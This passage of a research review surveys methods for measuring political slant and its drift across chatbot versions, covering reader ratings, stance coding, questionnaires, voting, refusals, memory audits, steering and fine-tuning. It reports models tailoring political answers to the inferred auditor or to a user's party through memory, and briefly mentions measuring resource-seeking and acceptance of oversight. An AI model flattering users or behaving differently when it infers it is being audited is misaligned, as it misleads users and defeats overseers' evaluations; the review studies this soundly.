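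The agreement between Democrats and Republicans is good evidence about the direction of the slant. If people treated their own views as neutral, Democrats should have seen mildly left-wing answers as centrist, but they mostly saw them as left-leaning too. The measured size of the slant depends on who is judging. Suppose Republicans place a chatbot 20 points left of neutral and Democrats place it 10 points left. A panel with equal numbers of each gives an average of 15. If 60 percent of next year's panel are Republicans, the average will be 16 even if the chatbot's answers are the same. People's idea of neutral can also change from year to year. A study of drift should therefore have the same people rate old and new answers together, in random order.

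Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed the models to be neutral. Readers found the resulting answers less slanted and of higher quality, and the Polarization Research Lab reports that the instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans. The neutral answers were more likely to contain words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". One Google model's answer on the death penalty included strong arguments from both sides and a statement that there was no consensus.

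The instruction changed both style and engagement, so the experiment can't show which one readers responded to. A researcher could test this by adding cautious words to an answer that still takes a side. If readers then rated the answer closer to neutral, an update that only made a chatbot hedge more would look like a move to the centre.

Perceived slant is therefore better treated as a separate construct than as the standard for every other measure. Hall acknowledges that readers may see an accurate answer as biased and an inaccurate one as neutral. Perception may matter most to a company that wants people of all parties to trust its chatbot, but it is indirect evidence of whether the chatbot now favours different policies. Hall also considers surveys of this size too costly to run regularly.

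### Coding stance on a named issue

In stance coding, the researcher names an issue, has a model write about it, and records whether the text is for, against or neutral. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) took 212 issues and 3,916 writing tasks, such as "write a blog about", from real conversations with chatbots. It gave each issue a neutral, a positive and a negative framing. Combining these with the tasks produced 2.49 million prompts, of which the study used 636,000.

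A language model sorted the responses into six categories: only for, mostly for, neutral or ambivalent, mostly against, only against, and refusal. On 500 responses that people had labelled, its F1 score was 0.77, or 0.88 when "only" and "mostly" were merged. It almost never confused "for" with "against", the mistake that would most distort a measurement of drift.

Naming the issue removes much of the topic-mix problem, because every version writes about every issue the same number of times. Partisan phrases also matter less, because an answer that supports more visas for the sake of border security still counts as "for".

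The choice of issues still affects any overall average, so researchers should also report results for each issue. A specific proposition, such as "Labour immigration should increase", leaves less room for the subject to change than a broad issue such as immigration.

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) used propositions of this kind before the Swedish election of September 2026. The study combined 107 propositions with 77 of the *IssueBench* writing tasks and three framings. Six models produced 146,350 usable texts from 148,302 attempts. Swedish voting-advice websites supplied the positions of all eight parties in parliament on 97 of the propositions.

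A text that is only for the proposition scores +2, one that is mostly for it +1, a neutral one 0, and the two categories of opposition −1 and −2. The model's position on an issue is the average over the writing tasks, without refusals. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts that were only for, 1 mostly for, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 only against, and it refused three times:

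position = (2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

The other five models averaged +0.83. The counts are worth reporting too, since texts on opposite sides can cancel out.

These positions measure agreement with a proposition and partly reflect the models' tendency to argue for whatever proposition they are given. Bruinsma and colleagues' example of a neutral prompt is a request for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro". No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any neutrally framed proposition, while Grok wrote mainly one-sided support for 50 of them.

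Two propositions that point in opposite political directions help to separate this tendency from political position. Besides the third legal gender, the models wrote about repealing the Gender Recognition Act. Half the difference between the two scores estimates how conservative a model's position is, and half their sum estimates its tendency to agree:

| | Repeal the Act | Third legal gender | Conservative position | Tendency to agree |
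|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | +1.92 | −0.46 | +1.19 | +0.73 |
| Other five models | +0.79 | +0.83 | −0.02 | +0.81 |

This calculation treats the propositions as exact opposites, which they are not, but it shows much more clearly that Grok and the others agree about equally readily and that only Grok leans to one side. Without this calculation, an update that made a chatbot more agreeable could look like drift. For example, with 60 left-wing and 40 right-wing propositions, a rise of 0.5 in every agreement score would move the left–right average 0.1 points to the left.

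All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between a model's distances to the parties remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The websites code a party's answers as −2, −1, +1 or +2, so a chatbot that scored 0 on everything would be closest to the party with the mildest answers, whether left or right. GPT, whose texts were mainly neutral on 77 of the 107 propositions, was between 1.52 and 1.78 points from every party.

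Röttger and colleagues found a clearer result in the United States. On 20 issues for which they had voters' opinions, the models were on average 0.27 points from Democratic voters and 0.77 from Republican ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. The voters were volunteers on a website, and the 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole.

Both studies used a language model to label the texts. Bruinsma and colleagues had prepared 540 responses for two human coders to check, but had not finished this check when they released their results. The labels for the Swedish texts are therefore less certain than those for the English texts.

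### Forced answers to questionnaires

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents must strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each statement, and the site then places them on an economic and a social axis. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that 10 of 12 earlier studies had pushed language models to choose one of these options.

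Without pressure to choose an answer, the share of valid answers ranged from zero to 76 percent, depending on the model. In a sample of the invalid answers, 63 percent gave arguments for both sides. A chatbot forced to choose may therefore give an answer it would not give an ordinary user. Forcing a choice also hides changes in whether a model takes sides, because a version that has stopped doing so still has to pick one.

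Small changes in wording greatly affected the results. Asking GPT-3.5 for its opinion of the statements, rather than how it perceived them, moved its economic score from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. The shift was larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump as the site placed them in 2020. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements.

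Companies replaced the models in that test long ago, but the problem persists. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) covers eight open-weight models in 14 languages and reports that wording, language and answer format can change the results. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) warns that agree-or-disagree formats can capture acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with any statement.

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, built a correction for acquiescence into their score. They used ten ways of asking and three forms of each statement, one of which reversed its political meaning. For each side, they subtracted the share of disagreement from the share of agreement, then combined the two:

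bias = (net agreement with the right − net agreement with the left) / 2

A model that agrees with everything scores 0. Using this formula, they compared the Political Compass with items from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey. The Political Compass exaggerated the left-wing lean of some models, including GPT-3.5. The two questionnaires also ranked the 11 models somewhat differently. On cultural issues, the rank correlation was 0.6, meaning the questionnaires put about 44 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

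### Positions from votes

Having models vote on real proposals avoids the vague slogans of a questionnaire. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, had models answer a Swiss election questionnaire and then vote on 48 national referendums, using summaries from the government's information booklets. On the questionnaire, eight leading models mostly agreed more with a party the further left it was. On the referendums, most of them agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party.

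A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict the direction of its referendum votes. The rank correlation was −0.25, but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate positive relationship. Some models may also have recalled the referendum results from their training data, since GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side 98 percent of the time.

Grok rejected 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large rejected 40, both at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. Barmettler interprets this as an aversion to change. But in the Swedish study, the same release of Mistral Large wrote mainly one-sided support for 31 propositions and mainly opposition to none. Its tendency to agree or disagree seems to depend on the task, so a researcher who gave two versions of a model different tasks could mistake the effect of the task for drift.

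Researchers can compare language models with politicians by estimating each one's ideal point, or political position, from votes. The simplest version of the method uses the same statistical model as semantic scaling, but applies it to votes on bills instead of counts of texts. Researchers don't have to decide in advance which bills are left-wing, because the pattern of votes shows how each bill separates the two sides. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) makes a related comparison between language models and parties, using real parliamentary motions.

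Whether a model counts as moderate depends on the people it is compared with. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 43 models about 1,221 bills in Congress, 1,749 Supreme Court cases and 46 policies from a survey of American voters. They built a separate scale for each comparison group and placed the models on it. On the scale with members of Congress, the models mostly fell between the two parties on the main dimension. On the scale with voters, every model was on the Democratic side, and several were further left than the average strong Democrat.

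The scale also needs enough people to define it. The data for the Supreme Court scale contained 40 models and only 16 justices, so differences among the models could have influenced the scale. To measure drift, it would be safer to estimate the scale from human votes alone and keep it fixed for every model version.

Aldahoul and colleagues argue that the models' moderate overall positions conceal strong liberal and conservative positions that offset each other. The separate scores by topic support this, but the overall measure of inconsistency adds little. They code each answer as +1 or −1 and calculate the variance, which then always equals 1 minus the square of the mean, so it only measures how evenly the answers are split. A chatbot that would give neutral answers to every question if allowed might also look inconsistent, because it has to choose a side each time.

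The models voted in a role, for instance after being told to pretend to be a member of the House of Representatives. When Aldahoul and colleagues removed the role from the voter survey, the answers mostly stayed the same, with agreement of about 0.7, where 1 is perfect. When they asked for an answer "as an LLM", several models refused to take a position.

### The person asking

Answers also depend on who appears to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models the same questions with different introductions. With no introduction, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 70 to 77 percent of 500 partisan survey questions. That share fell to 14 to 43 percent when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to 85 to 93 percent when the person claimed to be a progressive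 Democrat.

The models chose the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time when asked which answer an unidentified questioner would want. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that audits partly measure how models adapt their answers to an imagined auditor. If so, an update could shift a questionnaire score just by changing what the model infers about the person asking.

Real users rarely announce their party, but chatbots can remember earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit that Princeton researchers ran just before the November midterm elections. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent each question through the user's own account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

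Two LLM raters, from Anthropic and OpenAI, scored the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without knowing which ones drew on memory. ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice, so the researchers needed a baseline:

effect of memory = gap between a memory-on and a memory-off answer − gap between two memory-off answers

The effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. In one example, a Democrat in Michigan got a neutral answer with memory off and an endorsement of the Democratic candidate with it on.

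These figures are preliminary and the average effect is small, but the effects of an update may be small too. If someone questions their own ChatGPT account in January and again in June, a change in the answers could come from the model or from the five months of conversations in between. Changes in who asks the questions could also affect the results. If the average shift applied equally to both parties, replacing a panel of Democrats with a panel of Republicans would move the scores by 0.2 standard deviations without any change to the model.

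A study of drift must therefore hold the user's history fixed. Researchers can turn memory off, or load the same scripted conversations into a new account for each model version. Turning memory off may not be enough, since the model often still receives the user's name and approximate location. Sending questions through an API avoids personal history but also leaves out the public chatbot's instructions and tools. The Swedish study tested models in isolation, and Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) lists the effect of a user's history as a next step.

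### Agreement on direction, disagreement on size

Most of the American evidence, including Rozado's combined index, points to the left, though the checks differ on how far. The Swedish and Swiss results are more mixed.

| Check | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Reader ratings, US (Harrison) | Left of neutral for most companies | OpenAI's slant four times Google's |
| Stance coding, 20 US issues (Röttger and colleagues) | Closer to Democratic voters | 0.27 from Democrats, 0.77 from Republicans |
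| 1,540 US survey questions (Törnberg and Schimmel) | Closer to Democrats | On 57 to 63 percent of questions |
| Policy questions, beside US voters (Aldahoul and colleagues) | Democratic side | Some models beyond strong Democrats |
| Votes on US bills (Aldahoul and colleagues) | Mostly between the parties | Spread across nearly the whole gap |
| Stance coding, Sweden (Bruinsma and colleagues) | No distinguishable party | 1.45 to 1.92 from every party |
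| Swiss questionnaire (Barmettler) | Left | Correlation of −0.77 between a party's place from left to right and agreement |
| Swiss referendums (Barmettler) | Centre | Same correlation, +0.34 |

Even within a single set of answers, the measured size of a partisan lean can depend on which questions are counted. The models Törnberg and Schimmel tested were closer to Democrats on 57 to 63 percent of all the survey questions, but on 75 to 82 percent of the 293 most partisan ones. A report of drift in percentage points therefore needs to specify which questions were used.

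The checks can also rank companies differently. American readers in 2025 saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted and xAI's as the second most left-leaning. In the Swedish texts of 2026, GPT was the most neutral model, and Grok stood out for more conservative positions on migration, crime and gender. These differences may reflect changes in both companies' models, but the country, the questions and the measure also changed.

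A fairer comparison would apply at least two checks to the same answers from both versions. If reader ratings and stance codes both move right on the same issues, the model's stance has probably changed. If only the reader ratings move, a change in wording or emphasis is more likely.

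## Comparisons of one model's versions over time

In February 2026, Timoneda ran scripted conversations about abortion with Grok 3, then ran the same scripts with Grok 4.3 in July, keeping the questions and the apparent users the same. Grok's average position hardly changed, but the newer version answered a different set of these users and told them different things.

Each conversation imitates ordinary use. A scripted user greets the chatbot and, over several messages, reveals one of five views on abortion, ranging from strongly liberal through undecided to strongly conservative. The user then asks, "So should abortion be legal?" and presses twice for a direct answer. With 50 conversations for each view and three answers per conversation, each version gives 750 answers to score.

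An LLM rater decides whether an answer takes a position and, if so, scores that position from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Describing both sides without endorsing either counts as a refusal, but "I think both sides have real merit" counts as a position because the chatbot presents it as its own view.

In the main study, which covers models from six companies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored every answer. They agreed in 93.9 percent of cases, and their stance scores had a correlation of 0.92. A human coder's annotations of a sample of 700 correlated with theirs at 0.74. In the comparison of the two Groks, GPT-5.5 scored both versions, but no second rater checked its scores.

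A second rater can matter when answers are short. The abortion conversations ended with a question about free access to guns, where the correlation between the raters fell to 0.40. GPT-5.5 scored a bare "Yes" as 0, the most permissive position, while Claude scored it as 5. A version that only gave shorter answers could therefore appear to drift under one rater but not the other.

### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3

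The table shows how often each version took a position, and the average position it took when it did.

| User | Grok 3: answered | Grok 3: stance | Grok 4.3: answered | Grok 4.3: stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.24 | 29% | 4.41 |
| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.05 | 15% | 5.05 |
| Undecided | 0% | none | 7% | 3.30 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.90 | 33% | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.00 | 16% | 0.83 |

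Grok 3 took a position in 100 of its 750 answers, and 78 of those went to liberals. Grok 4.3 took a position in 150 answers, of which 66 went to liberals and 74 to conservatives. Grok 3 gave strongly liberal users answers that roughly matched their views. Grok 4.3 gave strongly liberal users answers slightly on the restrictive side of the midpoint, but it still accommodated strong conservatives.

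If refusals count as 5, the average moves only from 5.10 to 4.72. The reason is simple arithmetic:

average = 5 + share answered × (mean stance of the answers − 5)

When Grok took a position, its mean stance fell sharply, from 5.74 in February to 3.58 in July. But it took a position only 13 percent of the time in February and 20 percent in July, so refusals pulled the overall averages for both months close to 5.

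The larger figure also combines a change in stance with a change in which users Grok answered. If Grok 4.3 had kept its own positions but answered the same mix of users as Grok 3, the mean would have fallen from 5.74 to 4.45, instead of to 3.60, leaving out undecided users, whom Grok 3 never answered. By this calculation, 40 percent of the fall comes from the change in users. That share rises to 64 percent if the calculation changes the mix of users first and the positions second.

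Timoneda concludes that the newer version leans significantly more conservative. Its answers to strong liberals fit that conclusion, as does the fact that it answered conservatives more often. However, moderate conservatives got milder answers from Grok 4.3 than from Grok 3, so a "move to the right" describes only part of the change. The evidence is also limited. Grok 3 took a position in only two of its answers to strong conservatives, the comparison covers one issue, and the February conversations were not part of Timoneda's preregistered study.

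Grok 3 took a position in only 3 of its 250 replies to the first question, and 84 of its 100 positions came after it was pressed for an answer a second time. An audit that asked only once would have had almost no Grok 3 positions to compare with the 33 that Grok 4.3 took in its first replies.

### Drift that refusals create or hide

Dropping refusals from a mean score, as happens when an LLM rater marks them "NA", can create false drift between versions or hide real drift. Scoring refusals as 5, the scale's midpoint, solves neither problem. In this invented example, three versions of a chatbot answer four questions, and a rater scores each answer from 0 (left) to 10 (right).

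| | A | B | C | D | Mean, refusals dropped | Mean, refusals scored 5 | Change since version 1 on shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 5 | |
| Version 2 | refused | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 5.75 | 0 |
| Version 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | refused | 5 | 5 | +1 |

Version 2 answers B, C and D exactly as version 1 did, but leaving its refusal out of the average moves the mean one point to the right. Scoring the refusal as 5 still produces a false shift of 0.75. Version 3 has moved to the right on every question it answers, but its mean stays at 5 under both methods because it now refuses the question on which version 1 was furthest right.

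The comparison on shared questions is correct in both cases, but it doesn't measure how the chatbot would have answered the question it refused. If version 2 had been forced to answer question A, its score could have been anywhere from 0 to 10, and the change in its mean anywhere from −0.5 to +2. Timoneda calculates similar bounds. When Grok 4.3 took a position on abortion, its stance moved 0.73 points towards the user's side for each step along the scale of user identities. Replacing the refusals with the most extreme possible scores gives a range from −2.27 to 2.56 for this shift, so its direction is uncertain.

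Another approach is to estimate two scores, one for avoiding questions and one for leaning left or right. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, did this with 105 political statements. Their model of avoidance has the standard form

P(avoids i) = exp[α(i) · (θ − β(i))] / (1 + exp[α(i) · (θ − β(i))])

Here θ is the chatbot's general tendency to avoid taking sides, β(i) is how strong that tendency must be for the chatbot to avoid statement i half the time, and α(i) is how sharply the statement separates evasive chatbots from forthcoming ones. A second model estimates the chatbot's political lean from its remaining answers, which are graded on four levels from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

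ChatGPT 3.5 avoided 92.55 percent of the statements, while copies that the researchers had fine-tuned to be liberal or conservative avoided fewer than 2 percent. Wachter and colleagues conclude that earlier studies had overstated the bias of such chatbots. Their result does show that ChatGPT 3.5 rarely took sides when it was free not to, but it answered only about eight statements in an average run, which is little evidence about its lean. The study was also a pilot on models that are now long out of date. Still, measuring avoidance separately from lean would suit a study of drift, provided that the researcher keeps each statement's α and β fixed so that both versions are on the same two scales.

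### Even treatment from release to release

Averages can also hide changes in studies of how evenly models treat the two sides. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave models matching requests about 50 pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. A model might have to argue that each is good, then that each is bad. Combining the 50 pairs with four judgements and five ways of asking gives 1,000 pairs of requests.

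GPT-5.5 scored the answers in two ways. Sentiment consistency is higher when the two answers in a pair have similar rhetoric and framing. Helpfulness consistency is higher when the answers do what the user asked without refusing or hedging. The table shows scores for selected releases, in percent.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 48.6 | 24.4 | 36.5 |
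| Claude Opus 4.1 | 29.8 | 59.0 | 44.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3 | 64.3 | 51.8 |
| GPT-4o | 28.4 | 52.4 | 40.4 |
| GPT-5 | 42.6 | 86.8 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.4 | 50.8 | 43.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 76.3 | 57.2 |
| Grok 3 | 30.4 | 78.5 | 54.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4 | 87.6 | 67.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2 | 71.5 | 48.4 |

The averages for GPT and Grok rise and fall from one release to the next, while Claude's mostly rise. Comparing only Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 would show a modest decline and miss the large rise and fall in between. Part of that swing may come from comparing different products, since Grok 4.1 Fast is a variant built for speed.

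Claude 3 Opus has the highest sentiment consistency in the table and by far the lowest helpfulness. A model that treats both sides alike by declining to argue for either would score this way. A change to the system prompt can have a similar effect. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website, sentiment consistency rose from 39.3 to 50.8 and helpfulness fell from 64.3 to 52.4. The average of the two scores barely changed, from 51.8 to 51.6.

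These scores do not measure which side a model favors, so a model that flatters the left can have the same sentiment consistency as one that flatters the right. The name "helpfulness consistency" is also misleading, because the score is the average helpfulness of all the answers. A model that always helps one side and helps the other half the time can score the same as one that helps both three quarters of the time.

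The choice of rater and the wording of the requests affect scores as much as many of the changes between releases do. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.3 for helpfulness with GPT-5.5 as the rater and 45.1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Grok 4.3 scored 47.2 for sentiment consistency when the request was to write a paragraph and 7.2 when the request began "Tell me how". Phan and colleagues used the same rater and requests for every release, which removes the most obvious source of false drift.

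### How much a chatbot varies in a month

A difference between two versions means little unless we know how much one version's scores vary between runs. Vasilyev's 30 days of scores for presidential actions, from September and October 2026, measure this variation on a scale from −5 to +5. Each day had two runs of the same prompt, one immediately after the other, each in a fresh temporary chat.

He measured drift as the average absolute difference between scores d days apart:

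drift(d) = average of |score on day t + d − score on day t|

The formula ignores the sign of each difference, so random variation does not cancel out, and the result is above zero even for a chatbot that has not changed. The two runs on the same day provide a baseline, and they differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points on average for the Claude configurations and Gemini.

Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day. Vasilyev attributes this to the order of the list. Both runs on a given day presented the 40 actions in the same random order, and the order changed the next day. The effect depended little on how far a particular action had moved in the list, so it seems to come from the altered prompt as a whole. The design cannot fully separate the new order from the passing of a day, but the order is a much more plausible explanation than daily drift,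 because the effect appeared in all five chatbots and one more day of news could hardly change the score for a policy from years earlier.

The differences then grew slowly, by another 0.06 to 0.14 points between one day and 25 days. At 25 days they were 0.46 to 0.62 for the Claude configurations and Gemini. Different chatbots asked on the same day typically differed by 0.67 to 0.88, so switching to another chatbot changed the scores more than waiting nearly a month. The exceptions were two settings of Claude Opus 5, which differed by only 0.38, and Mistral, whose drift reached about 1.0 after its service changed mid-month.

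A researcher who asks two versions the same questions in different orders could mistake the effect of the order for drift. Using one fixed order avoids that, but the result may hold only for that order. It is safer to use several orders and give both versions the same ones.

### Moving right or moving to the middle

A 2025 study by Yifei Liu, Yuang Panwang and Chao Gu attracted wide coverage for finding that ChatGPT had moved to the right. They gave several ChatGPT models the Political Compass Test, repeating its questions more than 3,000 times (Desmarais, 2025). According to Gizmodo, they compared versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The answers remained left of centre, but the newer versions' answers were further right on both economic and social issues, and the difference was statistically significant.

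So many repetitions make it unlikely that the shift was due to chance, but they do not remove the effect of the questionnaire's wording or forced answers. The researchers say, in a passage that PsyPost quotes, that outside influences on the shift are difficult to isolate.

When a chatbot starts on the left, its score can move to the right whether it becomes more conservative or only more cautious. If it replaces "strongly agree" with "agree" on left-wing statements, for example, its score moves to the right even though it has not changed sides on any issue. *Changing Tunes* may have the same problem. Every week, it put its 200 questions, drawn from real regulatory changes in 12 areas of politics, to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The small shift to the right often coincided with new releases, but the answers also became more hedged over the same period.

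Claude Opus 5's scores in Vasilyev's data show the same ambiguity. On its five more neutral days in September, they moved towards zero for all four presidential administrations. The chatbots' average scores were positive for Obama and Biden and negative for both Trump administrations, so this move made Claude less favourable to the Democrats and less critical of Trump. Across all the chatbots, Obama averaged +2.65 and Trump's second term −2.95, a gap of 5.6 points. Cutting every score by a quarter would reduce the gap to 4.2 points, which could be mistaken for a shift to the right.

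The two explanations imply different changes in answers that started on the right. Greater caution should move those answers left, towards the centre, while a real shift to the right should move them further right. A researcher can therefore separate the explanations by breaking down the results by the older version's position on each question. This works only if the questions include some to which the older version gave right-leaning answers.

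### What makes an audit hard to repeat

Comparisons over time are hard to check once a model's older versions are withdrawn. *Revisiting the political biases of ChatGPT* (2023) found that the March 2023 version scored 2.8 percent right-wing on an online test for which Rozado had earlier reported about 30 percent left-wing, mainly from the January version. By May, the January version was no longer available, so nobody could check whether the model had changed or the two studies had tested it differently. Grok 3 is also no longer available, and it can be compared with Grok 4.3 only because Timoneda had kept full transcripts. Saving only the scores would be less useful, since a later researcher could not rescore the original answers with a new rater.

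Even a version that is still available may change from day to day. On six days in September, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its training cutoff as August 2026 instead of the usual January. On the same days, its comments were longer and it rated hypothetical reforms as less contested. It returned to normal for one day in the middle of this period. Vasilyev suspects that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name. There was no such clue in the episode with Claude Opus 5, which ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The published system prompt for Opus 5 had not changed. A researcher who tested each version on a single day could have picked an unusual day, so an audit should spread its questions over several days.

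Cen and colleagues also found small fluctuations in models with no internet access and with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, set to zero. Known updates could not explain these fluctuations, because an update would have caused a lasting shift.

A chatbot that searches the web can also change its answers because of the news, and a researcher may want to exclude that from a measure of drift. Cen and colleagues wrote 158 questions whose answers should not depend on the campaign, such as what a candidate's voting record was before 2024, and 415 whose answers might. They also ran three models both with and without web search. In principle, a change in answers to both sets of questions suggests that the model changed, while a change only in the second set, and only with web search, suggests that the news caused it.

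Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed around September 24 mainly on questions about the current campaign, even without web search, so the type of question alone did not identify the cause. With web search, the same model looked unusually stable because answers were cut off after 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, to save money. Many answers ended while the model was still restating the question, and those openings were much alike, so a length limit can hide drift.

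Events can also make survey questions outdated. Joe Biden left the presidential race two days before the daily queries began, so Cen and colleagues added Kamala Harris to the survey and kept the questions about Biden for continuity. They queried the models through developer APIs instead of consumer chatbots, partly because a chatbot's memory of past chats could have affected later answers. The study cost them $33,482, not counting credits from OpenAI and Google.

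### Text scaling on successive versions

These comparisons provide no direct evidence on whether text scaling can detect a change in one model's stance, because none of the five studies applied Wordscores, Wordfish or counts of partisan phrases to a model's successive versions. Timoneda used LLM raters, as did Phan and colleagues. Liu, Panwang and Gu used a questionnaire, and Vasilyev used the chatbots' own scores. Cen and colleagues turned each answer into a list of 384 numbers and measured its distance from the model's average answer to the same question. That distance shows that an answer has changed but not whether it has moved left or right.

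The case for using those methods on versions of a chatbot therefore still rests on tests with parties, legislators and news outlets. None of these comparisons would support a claim that a chatbot has moved to the right based on a rise in its Wordscores estimate or its use of Republican phrases, even a large and statistically significant one.

Researchers could start to fill this gap without access to any retired model. Cen and colleagues have published the answers they collected almost daily from 12 models, including answers from before and after GPT-4o's update in October 2024. The answers are short, but there are thousands for each day. Scoring them would show whether different scaling methods give the same direction for a change at that update. It would also show whether the methods produce a political shift on September 3, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet began to apologise before declining to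 predict the vote.

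## Experiments with a known shift, and how to validate a drift measure

Nobody knows whether, or how far, GPT-4o's political positions moved in October 2024, when the model switched from its May version to its August one. If two scaling methods disagreed about that change, researchers could not tell from the answers alone which method was right. They can get around this problem by shifting a model to the left or right themselves, through its instructions, training or internal activity, and checking whether the measure detects the change.

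Deliberately pushing a model's stance in a known direction tests a drift measure better than checking its agreement with experts about party manifestos, because so much else stays the same. Labour and Conservative manifestos differ in subject and vocabulary as well as position, and a method can rank them correctly by picking up any of these differences. When two copies of one model answer the same questions, their answers differ mainly because of the push. The researcher can also reverse the push, weaken it, or change the style but not the stance. However, the test works only if the push changes the model's stance, and several experiments show that it may not.

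### Personas that push the wrong way

The simplest way to shift a model's political answers is to assign it a persona. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open-weight models take the Political Compass Test in the role of 200,000 invented people, such as a French filmmaker and a Sri Lankan athletics coach. The models then repeated the test with "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" added to each description. The table shows the average change on the test's two axes, which run from −10 (left or libertarian) to +10 (right or authoritarian).

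| Model | Left label: economic | Left label: social | Right label: economic | Right label: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.68 | −1.25 | +1.42 | +2.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.74 | −0.95 | +4.52 | +3.71 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +2.83 | −0.40 | +1.59 | +1.36 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.12 | −1.09 | +1.82 | +1.83 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.02 | −1.90 | +4.67 | +7.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.90 | −1.89 | +5.20 | +6.87 |
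| Qwen2.5 72B | −1.77 | −2.35 | +5.55 | +6.88 |

The right-wing label worked on every model. The left-wing label moved every model in the intended direction on social questions, but it moved three of the four smaller models to the right on economics. Qwen2.5 7B moved further right under the left-wing label than under the right-wing one. The word "libertarian" in the label may be partly responsible, since in American politics it usually implies support for free markets. A researcher who assumed that the label had moved the models left could have rejected a valid measure for showing a move to the right.

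Some of the intended shifts were also no larger than those caused by rephrasing the prompt. Rephrasing moved Mistral 7B's average on the social axis by about 1.5 points, more than the left-wing label did. It moved Qwen2.5 72B's average by only 0.3 points, compared with 2.35 for the label. Significance tests could not separate these cases, because with so many paired comparisons all the shifts in the table are statistically significant, including those in the wrong direction. Bernardelle and colleagues therefore concentrate on the size of the shifts.

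The experiment used only forced answers to one questionnaire, so it did not test any text-scaling method. Researchers could use the same labels to generate ordinary written answers for a scaling method to score. The right-wing label moved the largest models by about 5 to 7 points on a 20-point axis, which is probably far more than most model updates do. A useful drift measure must detect a shift that large, but it might still miss a smaller, more realistic one.

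### Steering and fine-tuning

Steering changes a model's internal activity while it writes, so the researcher can set the strength of the change precisely. Tam found a direction in the activity of Llama 3.1 8B that separates Republican tweets from Democratic ones, and steered the model both ways along it while the model completed 150 political prompts.

The effect of the push depended on the prompt. On "Medicare for All would", the model praised the policy when pushed left and called it "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right. On the Obamacare prompt, it opposed repeal both times, and only the authorities it cited changed, from a Democratic senator to a group of medical associations. A measure that showed a large shift in stance on that prompt would be wrong, even though the researcher had pushed the model hard. Tam also could not trace some of the statements the model attributed to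 real politicians.

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that steering shifted the political leanings of multiple models in several languages, and that the shift was consistent across paraphrased prompts.

Fine-tuning comes closest to a real update. Rozado's LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT are known shifts, though each provides only one size of shift. But fine-tuning can change a score for reasons unrelated to the content of the training texts. According to *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025), fine-tuning changed models' scores on the questionnaire, but the political content of the training data made no systematic difference. Either the political texts didn't change the models' politics, or the questionnaire didn't detect the change. In either case, someone who compared a fine-tuned model only with the original could have mistakenly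 attributed the new score to politics.

### Graded doses and a matched control

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University designed an experiment that separates the effect of the fine-tuning content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. Kaplan measured whether a model seeks resources for itself, accepts human oversight and complies with harmful requests, but not its political positions, so using the design for ideology is a proposal.

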